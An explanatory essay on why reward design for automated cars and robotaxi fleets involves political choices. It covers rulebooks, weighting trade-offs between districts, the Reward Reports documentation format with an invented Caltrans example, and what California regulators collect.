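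In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a way to rank the drives of an automated car, which they called a *rulebook*. Each rule scores how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance, and some rules outrank others. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If neither of two rules outranks the other, the rulebook can leave two drives unranked, whereas a summed reward can always be used to compare them.

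Suppose a parked truck blocks a car's lane and a cyclist is passing the truck.

| Drive | Meters too close to the cyclist | Seconds across a solid line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If keeping clearance outranks staying within the line, and staying within the line outranks avoiding delay, then waiting is best and squeezing past is worst. With this ranking, nobody has to decide how many seconds a centimeter of clearance is worth, but waiting remains best even if the truck stays all afternoon. The designer can add a higher-ranked rule against blocking a street for more than a minute, but will probably need many such exceptions.

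Ranking works better for rules that protect people from injury than for delays at different scales. If delay to the network outranked delay to the passenger, a car would wait an hour to save other drivers one second. If the ranking were reversed, the car would hold up a thousand drivers for an hour to save its passenger one second. People want a trade-off in such cases, which a reward can express by summing the two delays.

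### Where the weights come from

The premise that many driving norms remain unspecified has better support than the premise that the scales conflict. Eight of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car drove well enough, so the engineers' impressions of the driving partly determined the balance between comfort and caution. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, so even a company with the right weights would struggle to prove they were right.

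It may be possible to specify norms that nobody has specified yet. Agreeing on a price for a small risk of death must once have seemed impossible, but government agencies now use one routinely. This example weakens the premise but supports the conclusion, because the agencies had to choose the figure.

Gilbert worries that companies will make such choices alone. A fleet operator could add congestion, pollution and road wear to its reward before anyone outside the company had measured them. This could well reduce all three, but the company would have decided how much weight to give the effects on a street before its residents, who might otherwise have boycotted the service or asked for a new zoning law, had any say. He adds that a reward with many such terms is harder for regulators to understand, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for harm.

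### A lower total and a worse-off district

Suppose everyone agrees on the scale, the variable and the weights, and the objective is total travel time in the city. The west produces 6,000 trips a day and the east 2,000. A fleet operator can leave its routes alone, send more of its through traffic down side streets in the east, or make a smaller change that helps both areas.

| Routing | Minutes per trip, west | Minutes per trip, east | Total hours |
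|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 20 | 2,667 |
| Through the east | 17 | 26 | 2,567 |
| Smaller change | 19.5 | 19.5 | 2,600 |

The objective selects the route through the east, which saves 100 hours a day and makes every trip from the east six minutes longer. The Ingolstadt simulation had a milder result of this kind: traffic as a whole became slightly faster, but human drivers lost time.

One reply is that the winners can compensate the losers. If time is valued at $20 an hour, each trip from the east loses $2 and each trip from the west gains $1. A charge of 67 cents on every western trip would cover the eastern drivers' losses and still leave western drivers 33 cents better off per trip. But the charge isn't part of the fleet's reward, and unless someone collects it, the plan makes eastern trips longer to make western trips shorter, without compensation.

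The designer could also count the east's minutes more heavily. A weight of 1.16 is enough to make the smaller change score highest, and minimizing the slower district's average trip time has the same effect. Both rules are easy to program, but arithmetic can't determine whether the east deserves a weight of 1 or 1.16, and the two districts have opposite interests in the answer. This is a stronger reason to call reward design political than Gilbert's premises, because it holds even if a single formula can cover every scale and every norm can be given a numerical value.

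### Writing the choices down

Gilbert and several co-authors proposed a way for outsiders to see these choices. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a document that a system's designers keep updating after its release. It has six sections:

- **System details:** who runs the system, and since when.
- **Optimization intent:** the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that the operator monitors, and known failures.
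- **Institutional interface:** whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation:** the exact reward, the data and the learning method.
- **Evaluation:** tests before and after release.
- **Maintenance:** when to review the system, what triggers an extra review, and a log of changes.

The separate list of monitored measures is useful because designers must state what they left out of the reward and why. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) want reward reports to become part of external oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties can audit a reward and people can challenge it in court.

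One worked example is an invented traffic-smoothing system at a freeway exit in Oakland, run by California's transport department, Caltrans. It recommends speeds and lanes to connected automated cars, and its reward at each step is

25 − |25 − speed of traffic| − 0.1 × sum over automated cars of (seconds by which the gap falls short of one)

with speed in meters per second. Because the formula is in the report, an outsider can check its weights. Ten automated cars that all follow at half a second lose only 0.5 points between them. In slow traffic, the reward favors such close following whenever it raises the speed by more than 0.5 meters per second.

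The log covers the first eight months.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Designers tested the system in simulation | First report |
| January 2021 | The road trial began | Caltrans agreed to meet Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks |
| February | Results fell short of the simulation | Designers lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 meters |
| April | The system handled diesel vehicles badly | Officials added measures of diesel traffic but left the reward alone |
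| May | Diesel traffic at the exit fell sharply | None |
| June | Residents near Emeryville complained of diesel vehicles on their streets | Officials called an emergency meeting and set up a task force |

The change in February affects area rather than time, although the report calls it a longer "planning horizon". With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.2 seconds, the time horizon was already about 200 seconds, and a car at the target speed needs only 32 seconds to travel 800 meters.

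The diesel problem in the story shows how a monitored measure can have the same flaw as a reward. Officials counted fewer diesel vehicles at the exit, but the vehicles had moved to residential streets that the new measures didn't cover. The regular meetings also excluded Emeryville, since they included only Oakland and Berkeley. The log helped officials connect the complaints with the system, but more than two months after they first noted the problem. The events are invented, so the example demonstrates the format but is not evidence that such reports prevent harm.

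### What operators disclose

The researchers who proposed Reward Reports wrote most of the early ones. These include a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, written in correspondence with its designers, and others on a film recommendation site and on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Outsiders can complete a report only with information the company has published. In the MuZero report, the limitations section is blank and some engineering details are marked as undocumented.

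For robotaxis, a complete public report would have to state the training objective, which Waymo has not published. California regulators instead collect figures on how safely individual cars drive. According to Knox and colleagues, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies testing automated cars to report every collision and how far the cars drive between disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early adds a disengagement but may prevent a collision, so one measure can worsen while the other improves.

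The utilities commission has figures that better describe the fleet as a whole, including Waymo's empty miles and its count of long stops during the San Francisco power outage. Requiring Waymo to report empty miles doesn't limit them, and neither figure measures how much the fleet delays other drivers or in which districts. To estimate that, the commission would need data on the fleet's routes at each hour and a model of traffic without the fleet.
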